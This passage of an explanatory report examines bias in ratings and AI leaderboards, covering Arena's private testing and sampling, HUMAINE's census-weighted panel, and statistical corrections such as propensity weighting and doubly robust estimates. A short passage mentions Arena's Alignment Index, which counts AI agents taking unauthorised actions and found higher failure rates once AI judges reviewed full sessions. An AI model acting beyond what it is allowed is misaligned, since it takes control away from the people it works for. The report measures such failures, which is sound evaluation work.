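New votes don't remove the effect of real differences between versions. Arena argues that helping companies find their best model is a good thing, which is true if Arena's voters resemble the model's eventual users. If they don't, testing 27 versions selects the one that best suits the people who happen to vote on Arena. The programmer Simon Willison criticised Arena's first response for not addressing the selection of the best score, and noted that publishing the withheld scores would also have shown the public how well companies were doing.

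Arena says that any company may test as many versions as its capacity allows, and that large companies submit more because they build more. It also says it helped the AI company Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025. Several of Singh's co-authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as acknowledged in the paper.

### Unequal numbers of votes

Singh and colleagues also found that some companies' models appeared far more often than others'. On some days, models from OpenAI or Google had a sampling rate of up to 34%, ten times the highest rate for the non-profit Allen AI. Over the whole period, OpenAI received about 20% of the data and Google about 19%.

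*The Leaderboard Illusion* puts the share that went to open models, which anyone can download, at 38.6%, close to Arena's own figure of 40.9%. The 38.6% includes models that publish their weights but not everything else. The 8.8% figure that Arena disputed covers only fully open-source models.

Extra votes make a score more precise but don't by themselves make it higher. However, uneven sampling can distort a Bradley–Terry ranking if a single strength score per model can't describe people's preferences. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 65% of the time. If voters compare every pair equally often, the three models tie. If they compare A with B 800 times and each of the other pairs 100 times, A scores about 44 points above C and 88 above B.

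Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy as of April 2026, says that new and leading models may appear more often, but that Arena now reweights the votes so that the sampling rates don't bias the scores. Reweighting can correct for how often each pair of models was compared, but it can't supply votes on pairs that were never compared, or show what today's visitors would think of a model removed a year ago.

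Singh and colleagues counted 205 public models that Arena had quietly withdrawn, while its official list of retired models had 47. Arena promised to make retirements clearer and now keeps a public list of them.

More appearances also give a company more examples of what Arena's visitors ask. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70% raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, an automated test. Arena replied that this test has 500 questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters. Still, the experiment makes it likely that training on Arena's prompts helps a model answer similar ones. If companies do this, the people who choose to use Arena influence both how models rank and what they become good at.

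### A new model's first votes and later ones

None of these studies measures how new models' scores typically change between their first votes and later ones. Arena's records contain only scattered examples.

According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company revised the score of OpenAI's image generator gpt-image-2 in May 2026, a few weeks after listing it, to reflect "Arena's full user base". In July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, although it had listed the model on 10 June. The changelog does not give the size of the changes or the reason for discarding the June votes.

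A score can move for several reasons, which call for different checks.

| Possible cause | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| Chance | The change is within the margin of error, and models' scores rise about as often as they fall |
| New opponents | The change disappears when only opponents from both periods count |
| A changing audience | The change remains with the same opponents, and win rates between older models move too |
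| A change to the model itself | The change remains with the same opponents and the same voters, while older models' win rates stay steady |

Even if a model's first 1,000 votes and its next 9,000 come from the same audience, chance alone can easily make the two resulting scores differ by up to 23 points. If companies select versions that scored well by luck, scores would also tend to fall.

A launch can also change who votes. In August 2025, Google's image generator "nano-banana" brought so many visitors to Arena that requests to create images turned up in the ranking for questions about images, and Arena had to filter them out. Because new models may also be shown to voters more often, much of a model's score may come from people who visit in the weeks after its launch.

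Arena has released its full history of published leaderboards, which would make a first study of drift possible. The study would have to account for how a published score usually combines old and new votes. If a score falls by 10 points while the number of votes doubles, the new votes alone would give a score about 20 points lower than the old ones did. Separating the causes of drift would also require the individual votes, and Arena releases only some of these.

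LMArena compared earlier and later votes within a session. About 70% of votes in its mid-2025 data were the first of their session. Including the later votes lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick.

One explanation is that a model has to continue a conversation that another model began. Gemini models lost less ground when the previous winning answer also came from a Gemini model, which supports this explanation. But those sessions come disproportionately from people who had just voted for Gemini and who may like its answers more. People who vote several times may also differ from those who vote once. Arena could separate these effects by randomly choosing which of the two previous answers the new models see.

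### Arena's methods in late 2026

Arena now waits for at least 1,000 votes, and usually more, before listing a model. If a company tested the model privately first, Arena marks the score as preliminary until it has enough votes from after the release. In its 2025 reply, Arena said it planned to require 2,000 new votes in some cases, but the current policy doesn't give a number. Marking a score as preliminary lets readers know it may change but doesn't adjust it.

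Arena has also begun collecting votes from people who didn't come to compare models. Since March 2026, it has turned 10% of ordinary chats with a single model into comparisons, and the resulting votes have counted since May. These conversations tend to have longer and harder prompts and more coding. The change should bring in a wider range of voters, but people can skip the vote, and Arena doesn't use skipped comparisons.

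In the new votes, people favoured the answer on the left, and models did better if a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added terms to its Bradley–Terry fit to estimate and remove both biases.

Some of Arena's newer rankings don't depend on votes. Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, ranks AI agents by what happens while people use them, such as whether users download the resulting files or complain. This method includes people who would never vote, but it can introduce other kinds of selection. Until 30 September, its score for following corrections counted only the turns after a user had corrected the agent, so an agent that made more mistakes had more chances to do well, and one that got things right the first time earned no credit. Arena now scores every turn that it can judge.

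In November Arena made a similar change to its Alignment Index, which measures failures such as unauthorised actions. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, a copy of Arena's announcements, says that AI judges now review every sampled session in full instead of relying on users to object. Measured failure rates generally rose, while the ranking stayed broadly the same. Arena changed the judges and the definitions of failure at the same time, so failures that users had not reported may account for only part of the rise.

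## Correcting by weights and statistical models

If a platform knows how its raters differ from the target population, it can correct the score without collecting new ratings, either by giving some ratings more weight than others or by modeling the decision to rate together with the opinion. Both approaches cost little, but they depend on assumptions about the people who didn't rate, which the platform can rarely check from the ratings alone.

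### Counting under-represented people more

Inverse propensity weighting counts each rating in proportion to one divided by its propensity. Someone with a 1% chance of rating stands in for 100 similar people, and someone with a 10% chance for only 10. The corrected average is

Σ (rating/propensity) / Σ (1/propensity),

where both sums run over the people who rated. The method needs an estimate of every rater's propensity. It assumes that people with the same estimated propensity are equally likely to rate, whatever they think of the item.

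A platform that knows only each group's size can weight a group's ratings by the group's share of the population divided by its share of the ratings. Suppose early users make up 20% of the population but cast 70% of 1,000 votes, the same mix as in the earlier reward-model example.

| Group | Votes | Votes for A | Weight | Weighted votes | Weighted votes for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early users | 700 | 560 | 0.2/0.7 = 0.29 | 200 | 160 |
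| Everyone else | 300 | 90 | 0.8/0.3 = 2.67 | 800 | 240 |

A's share falls from 65% to 40%, so B wins. The result is less precise, however, because 300 votes now count as 800. The usual measure of the remaining information is the effective sample size,

(Σ weight)² / Σ weight²,

which comes to about 457 here. The 1,000 weighted votes are thus about as informative as 457 equally weighted ones, and the margin of error grows from about 3 percentage points to 4.5. That is a small price for removing an error of 25 points.

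Weighting reduces the effective sample size much more as the mix of early and later raters becomes more lopsided. If early users had cast 95% of the votes, the effective sample size would be only 78. If they had cast all of them, no weighting could correct the score. Weighting is therefore hardest in an item's first days, when early raters distort its score most.

### Averaging group by group

Post-stratification gives the same answer by a different route. It estimates each group's average and combines the groups in their population shares:

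corrected average = Σ (group's share of the population × group's average rating).

For the votes above, this is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30%, or 40%. The platform needs to know each rater's group and the groups' true shares, perhaps from a census or its own customer records. The correction assumes that raters are typical of their group.

Narrower groups make that assumption more plausible but leave fewer ratings in each. Ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 possible groups, more than the number of votes in the example. Analysts often deal with this by pulling small groups' averages towards the overall average:

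estimate = (n × group's average + k × overall average)/(n + k),

where n is the number of ratings from the group and k sets the strength of the pull. If k is 50 and eight of a group's ten voters prefer A, compared with 40% overall, the estimate for the group is 47%. This stops a few odd votes from carrying a large weight, but it can also hide a small group whose opinions really are unusual.

### Differences that nobody recorded

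Early and later users may also differ in something the platform doesn't record, such as whether they use a chatbot for work or for fun. This biases the corrected estimate only if it also affects who votes within a group. Otherwise, each group's average already reflects the difference.

Suppose half of the later users are there for work, and 20% of them prefer A. The other half are there for fun, and 70% of them prefer A. Overall, 45% of later users prefer A. But if the work users are four times as likely to vote, A gets only 30% of later users' votes, as in the table, because 80% of those votes come from work users.

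If the early voters are typical of early users, A's true support is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 45%, or 52%. The raw votes overstate this by 13 points, while the weighted votes understate it by 12 points and give the wrong winner. Weighting corrects the overrepresentation of early users, but it magnifies the error from the later users' unrepresentative votes by raising their share of the result from 30% to 80%.

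The platform can't tell from the votes whether people who prefer B were more likely to vote than people in the same group who prefer A, but it can calculate how large that difference would have to be to change the winner. If B's supporters were 1.5 times as likely to vote, A's true support is 48%, and B still wins. At about 1.6 times, the two are tied, and at twice, A leads with 55%. The platform then has to judge whether a ratio of 1.6 is plausible.

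Morandi and Viswanathan measured the effect in a simulation of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. They took AI answers that GPT-4 had already scored, of which 62.5% counted as good, and simulated which ones would get feedback. When only the topic of a conversation affected who clicked, weighting by topic came within 0.2 percentage points of the truth. When dissatisfied users were also up to ten times as likely to click, the plain average was 36 points too low, and the weighted one was still 25 points too low. (The paper's abstract puts the plain average's smallest error at 25 points, but its results show 2.5 points for the case where only the topic mattered.)

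More clicks wouldn't have solved the problem. Suppose 1,000 conversations on one topic produce 20 thumbs-up and 80 thumbs-down. We would expect these counts if 20% of the users were satisfied and everyone had a 10% chance of clicking. We would expect the same counts if 50% were satisfied, with click rates of 4% for satisfied users and 16% for the others, or if 80% were satisfied, with rates of 2.5% and 40%.

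Morandi and Viswanathan choose between such explanations by assuming in advance that about 7% of satisfied users click and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to click. These assumptions, which the data could still adjust, cut the error from 36 points to 8. In 50 simulations, the method's 95% interval always contained the true value, but it was typically 40 points wide.

The method may not work as well in practice, because the satisfied users in the simulation had an average click rate of 7%, which made the assumption unusually accurate. When dissatisfaction had no effect on clicking, the method was 12.5 points off, far worse than simple weighting. Morandi and Viswanathan argue that operators can get the necessary figures from their own feedback data. But in the example above, thumbs-down outnumber thumbs-up by four to one under all three explanations, so operators can't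 tell from that ratio how much more likely dissatisfied users are to click.

### Modelling the decision to rate

The economist James Heckman developed a method in the 1970s for cases where an unrecorded influence affects both the decision to take part and the outcome. Applied to ratings, it supposes that each person has some willingness to rate, and rates if it is high enough. If the unrecorded parts of willingness and opinion together follow a bell curve, then for people with the same recorded traits

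average among raters = average among everyone + r × σ × λ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of opinion, r is the correlation between unrecorded willingness to rate and opinion, and λ is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off for rating, divided by the share of people who rate. λ depends only on that share. It is 1.76 if 10% of people rate, 1.16 if 30% do, and zero if everyone does.

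The method needs data on people who didn't rate. In practice it also needs something that changes people's chance of rating but not their opinion, such as a reminder sent to a random half of buyers. Suppose 10% of buyers rate a product without a reminder, and their average is 4.03 stars. With a reminder, 30% rate it, and the average is 3.85. Dividing the 0.18-star difference by the 0.60 difference in λ gives r × σ = 0.30. Without a reminder, λ is 1.76, so the average rating is 0.30 × 1.76, or 0.53 stars, too high. The average opinion of all buyers is therefore 3.5 stars.

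This estimate depends heavily on the bell curve, because it extends a pattern seen between 10% and 30% participation to 100%. If the average instead fell in a straight line as participation rose, the estimate of the true average from the same two figures would be 3.2. A stronger reminder that got 60% of buyers to rate would narrow the gap between the two estimates.

Many platforms lack the necessary data. In *Aggregation of Consumer Ratings*, Dai, Jin and colleagues (2012) decided against modelling selection on the restaurant site Yelp because the reviews don't record people who stayed away from a restaurant, or who ate there and wrote nothing. Any assumption about those people would have been untestable and could have produced spurious results.

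### From film ratings to hidden influences

*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) applied propensity weighting, already common in surveys and medical research, to recommender systems, which predict what people will like. People mostly rate films they expected to enjoy, so a system can look accurate on the available ratings but predict badly for the films people didn't rate.

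Schnabel and colleagues filled in a complete table of ratings for 944 people and 1,683 films, then revealed about 5% of it. A three-star rating was a quarter as likely to be revealed as a four- or five-star one, and a one-star rating only 1/64 as likely. They compared two sets of predictions, one with five stars predicted for some one-star films and the other with five stars predicted for the same number of four-star films. The average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars across the full table, but 0.011 and 0.173 on the revealed ratings, so the worse set looked better. Weighting the revealed ratings recovered the true errors almost exactly, but only because the researchers knew how likely each rating was to be revealed.

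With real data they had to estimate them. Yahoo had about 300,000 ratings of songs that users had chosen for themselves, and 5,400 of these users had also rated ten songs picked at random. Schnabel and colleagues used 5% of the random ratings to estimate how the chance of rating a song depends on liking it:

propensity of a rating = (its share of volunteered ratings × overall chance of rating)/(its share of random ratings).

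If five-star ratings made up 25% of the volunteered ratings but only 5% of the random ones, for example, people would be five times as likely as average to rate a song they loved. A prediction method trained with these weights had a mean squared error of 0.99 on the remaining random ratings, compared with 1.89 without weights. In a smaller test, where 290 people rated coats in a simulated shop, the error fell only from 1.20 to 1.09. There the propensities came from recorded traits such as age and the type of coat, without any random ratings. The smaller improvement is what one would expect if liking an item affects the chance of rating it, though the shop differed from Yahoo in many other ways that could also explain it.

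The Yahoo method depends mainly on the random ratings. For the overall average across all songs, the weights only reproduce the average of the random sample. They are more useful for applying information from that small sample to individual songs and listeners. This assumes that liking a song has the same effect on the chance of rating it for every song and listener. A novelty song that people rate as a joke would break that assumption.

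Schnabel and colleagues also found that deliberately overestimating small propensities can help, because it limits the largest weights. In the example with 1,000 votes, a later user's vote counts 9.3 times as much as an early user's. Capping the ratio at 4 raises the effective sample size from 457 to 656, but it also moves A's share from 40% to 48%. That shift outweighs the gain in effective sample size here, but capping can be worthwhile when a few raters would otherwise decide the result.

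### A second chance to be right

Later work often combines weights with a prediction of what the silent people would have said. The doubly robust estimate is

average prediction for everyone in the population + weighted average of (rating − prediction) among raters.

The last term uses the raters to correct errors in the predictions. The estimate is right if either the predictions or the weights are right. For example, if the predictions for the 1,000 votes wrongly give A 50% among later users instead of 30%, the estimate is still right as long as the weights are. If the weights wrongly treat all votes equally, it is still right as long as the predictions are.

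| Predictions | Weights | Average prediction | Correction | Estimate for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 40% | 0 | 40% |
| Wrong | Right | 56% | −16 points | 40% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 56% | −6 points | 50% |

The method needs recorded traits for both the raters and the whole target population. Platforms often have these. *Generative Augmented Inference of LLM-generated Data for Market Research* (2026) points out that a company may be able to survey only some of its users but already holds basic data on all of them.

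Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested the approach on ratings of AI answers. They made the raters and conversations unrepresentative and removed some ratings. To improve the predictions, they added ratings like those an AI model might give when told to answer as a person of a given age or race. In the main tests, they simulated these AI ratings by adding controlled errors to the true ones. They used three datasets: one fully artificial, one of PRISM conversations with GPT-5 ratings standing in for human ones, and one of human safety ratings from DICES. The table shows the average error of each method.

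| Method | Artificial data | PRISM (scale 1–100) | DICES (scale 1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.73 | 1.30 | 0.10 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.48 | 25.49 | 0.17 |
| Simulated AI ratings alone | 0.37 | 10.00 | 0.34 |
| Doubly robust (better version) | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.02 |

Weighting alone did worse than no correction on two of the three datasets. Guerdan and colleagues warn that small propensities make weighted estimates erratic, but the 25-point error on PRISM hardly varied between runs. Their formula is a more likely cause, because it divides by the number of raters instead of the total weight. If the estimated weights average 0.7 when they should average 1, an average rating of 80 becomes 56. Dividing by the total weight, as in the formula at the start, would prevent this.

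The doubly robust method's 95% intervals contained the true value in 100%, 93% and 86% of cases on the three datasets. In a follow-up on DICES with ratings from real AI models, its intervals still contained the true value more often than those of RePPI, which doesn't account for unrepresentative raters. But all these tests relied on the assumption that people with the same recorded traits rate alike in both populations, so none included an unrecorded influence such as work or leisure.

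Li (2026) sets out a theorem in *PUID* that weighted and doubly robust estimates remain biased if an unrecorded trait affects both who rates and how they rate, even when the predictions and propensities are as accurate as the recorded traits allow. In the work-and-leisure example, the predictions for the two groups would be 80% and 30%, and the weights would be 0.29 and 2.67. The doubly robust estimate would be 40%, but the true figure is 52%.

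Some researchers respond by collecting a small set of random ratings. Others set a limit on how far the true propensities could be from the estimates, and train a system to do well in the worst case within that limit. Li's method sets a separate limit for each combination of user and item. It assumes that hidden influences are weak if recorded traits already predict well who will interact with an item.

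Good predictions of who rates don't guarantee that the remaining selection is harmless, though relying on them seems reasonable as a rule of thumb. A site might correctly predict that almost nobody will rate a certain film, and the few who do could still all be fans. Meng's identity shows that when few people rate, even a tiny remaining correlation between rating a film and liking it can produce a large error.

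### Yelp scores that follow a changing restaurant

Weights can also reflect how much each review reveals about an item as it is today. Dai and colleagues built a score of this kind from 134,730 Yelp reviews of 4,101 restaurants in Seattle, written between 2004 and 2010. In their model, each reviewer forms an imperfect impression of the restaurant's current quality and posts

rating = (1 − w) × (impression + leniency) + w × best estimate of quality.

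The best estimate combines the reviewer's impression with all the earlier reviews. The parameter w measures social influence, and a negative value means the reviewer exaggerates any disagreement with the crowd. Leniency depends partly on how many reviews the person has written and whether they usually eat at similar restaurants. Quality drifts at random from one quarter to the next. The model infers the impressions from the ratings and combines them to estimate current quality.

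Reviewer accuracy mattered little. Yelp gives "elite" badges to some prolific reviewers, who wrote about a third of the reviews. Their impressions had a typical error of 0.93 stars, compared with 0.99 for everyone else. Since the best weight is inversely proportional to the squared error, an elite review should count only about 12% more than an ordinary one.

Social influence was also weak. When the model treated quality as constant, reviewers seemed to follow earlier reviews somewhat. When it allowed quality to change, w fell to 0.01 for elite reviewers and −0.12 for the others. Much of the apparent copying was probably several reviewers noticing the same change in quality, such as a new chef. This supports the earlier doubt about Xie and colleagues' estimates for Amazon and TripAdvisor, which rest on the assumption that opinion of each item stayed fixed.

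Changing quality made the biggest difference. The quarterly changes had a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.13 stars. Because independent changes partly cancel out, this amounts to about a quarter of a star a year, rather than the half star that Dai and colleagues give. At that rate, if a restaurant gets one review a month, each new review should eventually get about 7% of the total weight, and a review's weight should halve roughly every nine months. In a plain average of 60 reviews, each one counts for 1.7% regardless of its age.

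Ratings tended to fall as time passed after a restaurant's first review, even after adjustment for the calendar year and the reviewers' traits. If early reviewers were too generous, the fall is a bias and the model removes it. Under that assumption, the plain average at the end of the data differed from the model's score by more than 0.15 stars for 41% of restaurants and by more than 0.25 stars for 19%. If the restaurants got worse, the fall is real and the model keeps it, which reduces those shares to 19% and 5%.

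The model can't show which reading is right, so it doesn't establish whether Yelp's early diners were fans, as Li and Hitt's early book buyers were.

Differing from the plain average doesn't prove that a score is more accurate either. In simulations, the new score tracked true quality much better, but Dai and colleagues had simulated the ratings from their own model. They also report that averages of only the last 6, 12 or 18 months "perform worse", meaning that these are further from the model's score. In a survey of 239 people, 87% wanted recent reviews to count more, which shows that the idea is popular. A better test would be which score best predicts each restaurant's next reviews.

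A complicated score is also harder to check than a plain average. If a statistical model lowers a restaurant's rating by half a star, the owner may suspect Yelp of favouring its advertisers. Some sites have accepted that risk. Dai and colleagues note that Amazon now uses machine learning to combine its ratings.

### HUMAINE and census weights

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) presents HUMAINE, a weighted AI leaderboard built as an alternative to rankings based on volunteers' votes. The researchers paid 23,404 people in Britain and the United States to compare 28 models. They recruited from 22 groups: three age groups and four ethnic groups in each country, three political groups in the United States and five in Britain. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models at once, for at least three turns. They then picked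 a winner overall and on four specific qualities, or declared a tie.

The analysis extends the Bradley–Terry model to allow for ties and differences between groups. The chance that a participant prefers model A is

e^η/(e^η + e^−η + ν),

where ν sets how common ties are. A's advantage, η, is the difference between the two models' general skill plus an adjustment for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. Suppose ν is 0.25 and A's general advantage is 0.1, with an adjustment of +0.2 for people under 35 and −0.2 for people of 55 and over. Then A beats B by 58% to 32% among the younger group and loses by 40% to 49% among the older one. The remaining comparisons are ties.

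The model is hierarchical, so it pulls the groups' adjustments towards zero unless the data clearly support them. To get a score for the whole population, Petrova and colleagues average the adjustments, weighting them by each group's share in the census.

On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model, for example, fell from first among Americans under 35 to fifth among those 55 and over, and from second to tenth in Britain. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, with a 96% probability of being the best of the 28 models, but newer models have since overtaken it.

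Some of these shifts are probably due to chance. Each group made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or roughly 130 to 190 for each model, and many of the lower-ranked models were nearly tied, so a tiny change in score could move one of them several places. But the groups had similar amounts of data, so chance should affect age, politics and ethnicity about equally. The larger shift for age is therefore probably real.

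The census weights treat age, ethnicity and politics separately. This works if their effects add together, but not if, say, young conservatives like a model that neither young people nor conservatives like in general. Petrova and colleagues looked for such combinations in how often people declared ties. Combinations accounted for 7% of the variation between groups for age and politics in the United States, and 50% for politics and ethnicity in Britain.

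The British figure may be inflated because one combination had only 26 comparisons, which gives its tie rate a typical error of about 6 percentage points. The check is also indirect, since two groups can declare ties equally often and still prefer different models. Petrova and colleagues left combinations out of the model because they would have made it harder to interpret and because groups defined by all three traits would often have been too small.

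They also do not compare the ranking with and without census weights, so it is unclear how much the weights changed it. Weighting by age may have had little effect, since three age groups recruited in equal numbers are already fairly close to the adult population. Recruiting a balanced group also avoids much of the information loss that extreme weights cause.

Census weights can't correct for the decision to join the panel. All the participants had signed up with Prolific, a company that supplies people for paid online studies, so Petrova, Gordon and Blindow's criticism of volunteer leaderboards applies in part to their own. All three work for Prolific, which stands to gain if developers come to prefer paid panels to volunteers. This doesn't invalidate the results, and the data are public. People of 55 and over who do online studies for money may be more comfortable with technology than others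 of their age. If so, the weights give older people the right share of influence, but the panel's older members don't represent their age group, and the true difference between generations could be larger than 2.8 places. Comparing these members with randomly invited people of the same age would show whether it is.

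## Correcting by sampling and display

Weights and statistical models work with the ratings a platform already has. A platform can also change whom it asks for ratings, or what people see before they rate. These changes usually cost more than applying a formula, but they can bring in opinions that volunteers would never have given.

### Random invitations

The most direct remedy for self-selection is to pick people at random from the target population and ask them to rate a particular item. Enthusiasts then can't choose which items to rate or make sure they rate first. The platform needs a list of the target population, such as everyone who bought a certain camera, and people may tire of the requests.

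The platform can't control which of the people it invites will answer. Suppose 60% of respondents like the item. If 80% of the people invited responded, the share of everyone invited who like it is between 48%, if all the nonrespondents dislike it, and 68%, if they all like it. If only 10% responded, the range is 6% to 96%. The platform may therefore learn more by inviting 500 people and reminding them several times than by inviting 50,000 people once.

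### Community Notes' check against invited raters

X uses random invitations to check notes that are about to appear. It asks randomly chosen contributors to rate a note, and their answers are population-sampled ratings. The software calculates a separate note intercept from these ratings and compares it with the ordinary one. It holds back a note that is due for display if three conditions are met:

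- The note has at least eight population-sampled ratings from qualifying raters, with two or more from each side.
- Its random-sample intercept is at most 0.30.
- Its random-sample intercept is more than 0.15 below its ordinary intercept.

| Ordinary intercept | Random-sample intercept | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.17 | Held back |
| 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.13 | Shown |
| 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.22 | Shown |

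X shows the second note because the gap is too small to block it, and the third because its random-sample intercept is above 0.30. The third note is the earlier example, in which 60% of each side find the note helpful and those people are three times as likely as the others to rate it. Ratings from a representative group would give it an intercept of 0.33, which is too low for display, but it still passes the check.

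With only eight ratings, the result also depends heavily on chance. Without the penalties on large estimates, an ordinary intercept of 0.42 means that about 69% of raters find the note helpful. If four sampled raters from each side choose between Helpful and Not Helpful, X holds the note back when no more than four of the eight choose Helpful. This would happen 21% of the time even if contributors in general liked the note as much as the volunteers did. If only 40% of contributors found it helpful, X would hold it back 83% of the time. With 40 sampled raters, X would hold the note back about 2% of the time in the first case and 96% in the second.

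The check can only block notes, so a note with an ordinary intercept of 0.35 stays hidden even if its random-sample intercept is 0.50. This is a serious limitation, because X's software already misses many helpful notes in the simulations by Truong and colleagues. Publishing a note based on eight ratings would be risky, but X could invite more people to rate a note when its random-sample intercept is high.

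Contributors also choose whether to answer an invitation, and those with strong views about a note may be the most likely to answer. There seems to be no published evaluation of the check, so it is unclear how many notes it stops or how many of those deserved to appear. Community Notes publishes its scoring code and releases its notes and ratings daily, so outside researchers should be able to rerun the scoring without the check. X could also ask a second random group to rate the notes the check held back, to find out whether it stops the right ones.

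### Quotas by group

With quotas, a platform decides in advance how many ratings to collect from each group, as PRISM and HUMAINE did. In the earlier example of 700 votes from early users and 300 from later ones, the weighted votes carried only as much information as 457 equally weighted votes. If the platform had recruited 200 early users and 800 later ones to match the population, it would have needed no weights and lost no information.

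This advantage disappears if the platform can't recruit. If it ignored surplus votes, it would keep all 300 votes from later users but only 75 from early ones, or 375 in total, so weighting makes better use of the data. If it waited for 800 later users and the mix stayed the same, it would have to collect about 2,670 votes.

Quotas also don't correct for differences within a group. If later users who come for work vote more readily than those who come for fun, as in the earlier variation, work users will fill most of the 800 places, and the result will be as wrong as the weighted one. Inviting people at random within each group would help, provided most of them answer.

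X has also tried to balance its raters without turning anyone away. *Needs Your Help ranking*, a page from older Community Notes documentation, describes a tab that shows contributors ten posts with notes that need more ratings. The tab is meant to make it more likely that people with different perspectives rate each note, but contributors still decide whether to open it and which notes to rate.

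### Reminders to all buyers

A shop can ask every buyer for a review instead of waiting for those with strong feelings. Karaman studied such requests at a large hotel group that sends guests a private satisfaction survey after their stay. The group also invited about a quarter of those who completed it, chosen at random, to post a public review. The main analysis covered 389,789 survey takers, and Karaman had the private rating of each one, including those who never posted a review.

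Karaman's fitted model implies these chances of posting a review:

| Private rating | Without an invitation | With an invitation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 out of 10 | 1.5% | 59% |
| 7 out of 10 | 0.2% | 37% |
| 10 out of 10 | 0.6% | 60% |

Among uninvited guests, those who privately gave a 1 were more than six times as likely to post a review as those who gave a 7, compared with 1.6 times as likely among invited guests. Karaman measured the mismatch between reviewers and all survey takers with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 0.078 for uninvited reviewers and 0.016 for invited ones.

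The average rating, however, was no more accurate. For a typical hotel, Karaman's simulation gave these results:

| Ratings | Average (out of 5) | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Private ratings of all survey takers | 4.41 | 0.69 |
| Public ratings if the hotel invites nobody | 4.49 | 0.77 |
| Public ratings if the hotel invites everyone | 4.51 | 0.64 |

Very satisfied guests were the largest group, and they were over-represented with or without invitations. Among uninvited reviewers, extra complaints partly offset the extra praise. Invitations reduced the excess complaints, which improved the mix of ratings but did not lower the average. A shop that judged its reminders only by the average would therefore miss most of their effect.

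Elsewhere, asking people for reviews does seem to change the average. Karaman cites a 2017 study by Askalidis and colleagues that found unsolicited reviews were more negative than solicited ones. Steam's prompt for reviews also raised the share of positive ones. The effect presumably depends on who had not been leaving reviews before. A shop that starts sending reminders should therefore be careful when comparing new products with older ones, whose reviews mostly came from people who wrote without being asked.

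About half of the invited guests posted a review, an unusually high share. They had just completed a survey, and people who agree to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one. But only about 2% of the guests who received the survey completed it, so even with invitations, only about one guest in a hundred would post a review. The invitations made reviewers more like survey takers, but it isn't possible to tell from the study how closely survey takers resembled other guests. It also covered only members of the group's loyalty programme.

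Reminders can't reach people who didn't buy, so they don't correct the bias that arises in Li and Hitt's model when the first buyers are fans.

Complaints may also move from one site to another. The hotel group first tried invitations for one week at about 250 randomly chosen hotels. Karaman estimates that this cut one-star reviews on TripAdvisor by 48% over 120 days at the 151 American hotels in the trial. The fitted figures imply about 27 such reviews instead of about 50. But those hotels probably collected only about 1,400 surveys during the trial week, about 70 of them from very dissatisfied guests. The invitations could explain the whole fall only if a third of these guests would otherwise have posted one-star reviews on TripAdvisor. That seems too many, so chance probably accounts for much of the difference.

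If people with moderate opinions ignore reminders, a platform can offer them an incentive to write a review. In *Incentives Can Reduce Bias in Online Reviews*, Marinescu, Klein and colleagues support this approach with data from Glassdoor, a site where people review employers. They argue that people with moderate opinions are less motivated to write, and that an incentive can make up for this.

Businesses that request reviews should not choose recipients by how pleased they seem. Karaman mentions reports that some hotels used TripAdvisor's invitation service to contact only guests they expected to praise them. Even honest reminders may produce reviews for the wrong products. Choi, Kim and Seo (2026), in *Do Review Solicitations Elicit Reviews Where They Matter for Sales*, point out that shops aim their requests at reviewers, while the benefits go to later buyers. If a shop reminds every customer,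 most of the new reviews will be for its best-sellers, which usually have plenty already.

### Hiding scores

A platform can hide an item's score from raters until they submit their own rating. This has little downside, since anyone who isn't rating can still see the score. It prevents raters from copying the score while they rate, but they may remember it from when they chose the product, and the score still influences who buys.

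A stricter design hides the score from everyone until the item has, say, ten ratings. In the earlier model, where each rater gives half the weight to the displayed average, this would reduce the share of the first rater's error that remains after 100 ratings from 11% to about 3%. The share falls because the first ten ratings would be independent and count equally.

The delay does not, however, reduce a bias that all ten raters share, because later raters still move towards their average. In the earlier example of ten fans who overrate a product by half a star, the score after 100 ratings is 0.16 stars too high with or without the delay. So a delay helps against a single odd first rating, like those in the beer study, but helps much less against an unrepresentative group.

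The delay also leaves readers without a score to go on, and many items might never collect enough ratings to show one. A shop could reveal the scores of competing products on the same day to avoid a race to show the first score, like the one in the *Beyond the Stars* quiz experiment.

Hiding scores may make ratings less representative in one respect. In Karaman's study, guests who posted without an invitation saw the hotel's average rating on the form, while invited guests didn't. Among guests who privately rated the hotel 2 out of 10, 40% of the uninvited reviewers publicly gave it more than one star, compared with 4% of the invited ones. In the simulation, such changes halved the mismatch between uninvited reviewers and all survey takers, from 0.066 to 0.033, because they reduced an excess of extreme ratings. This fits the conclusion of Sterner's survey that reducing one kind of error by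 design often makes another worse.

These changes may have causes other than copying. Invited guests could simply keep the star rating already filled in from their survey answer, while other guests had to choose one. Also, a guest whose private rating converts to one star can only move up, so any slip or change of mind will look like a move towards the average. A better test would give every guest an empty form and show the hotel's average to a random half.

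### Random assignment of items

If a platform randomly chooses which items each person rates, neither people's tastes nor an item's early score can affect who rates it next. An item's first 20 raters and its next 20 should then differ only by chance, because both groups come from the same pool. Random assignment therefore prevents both self-selection bias and selection feedback. It doesn't prevent people from copying earlier ratings unless the platform also hides the score, and it can't make the pool representative.

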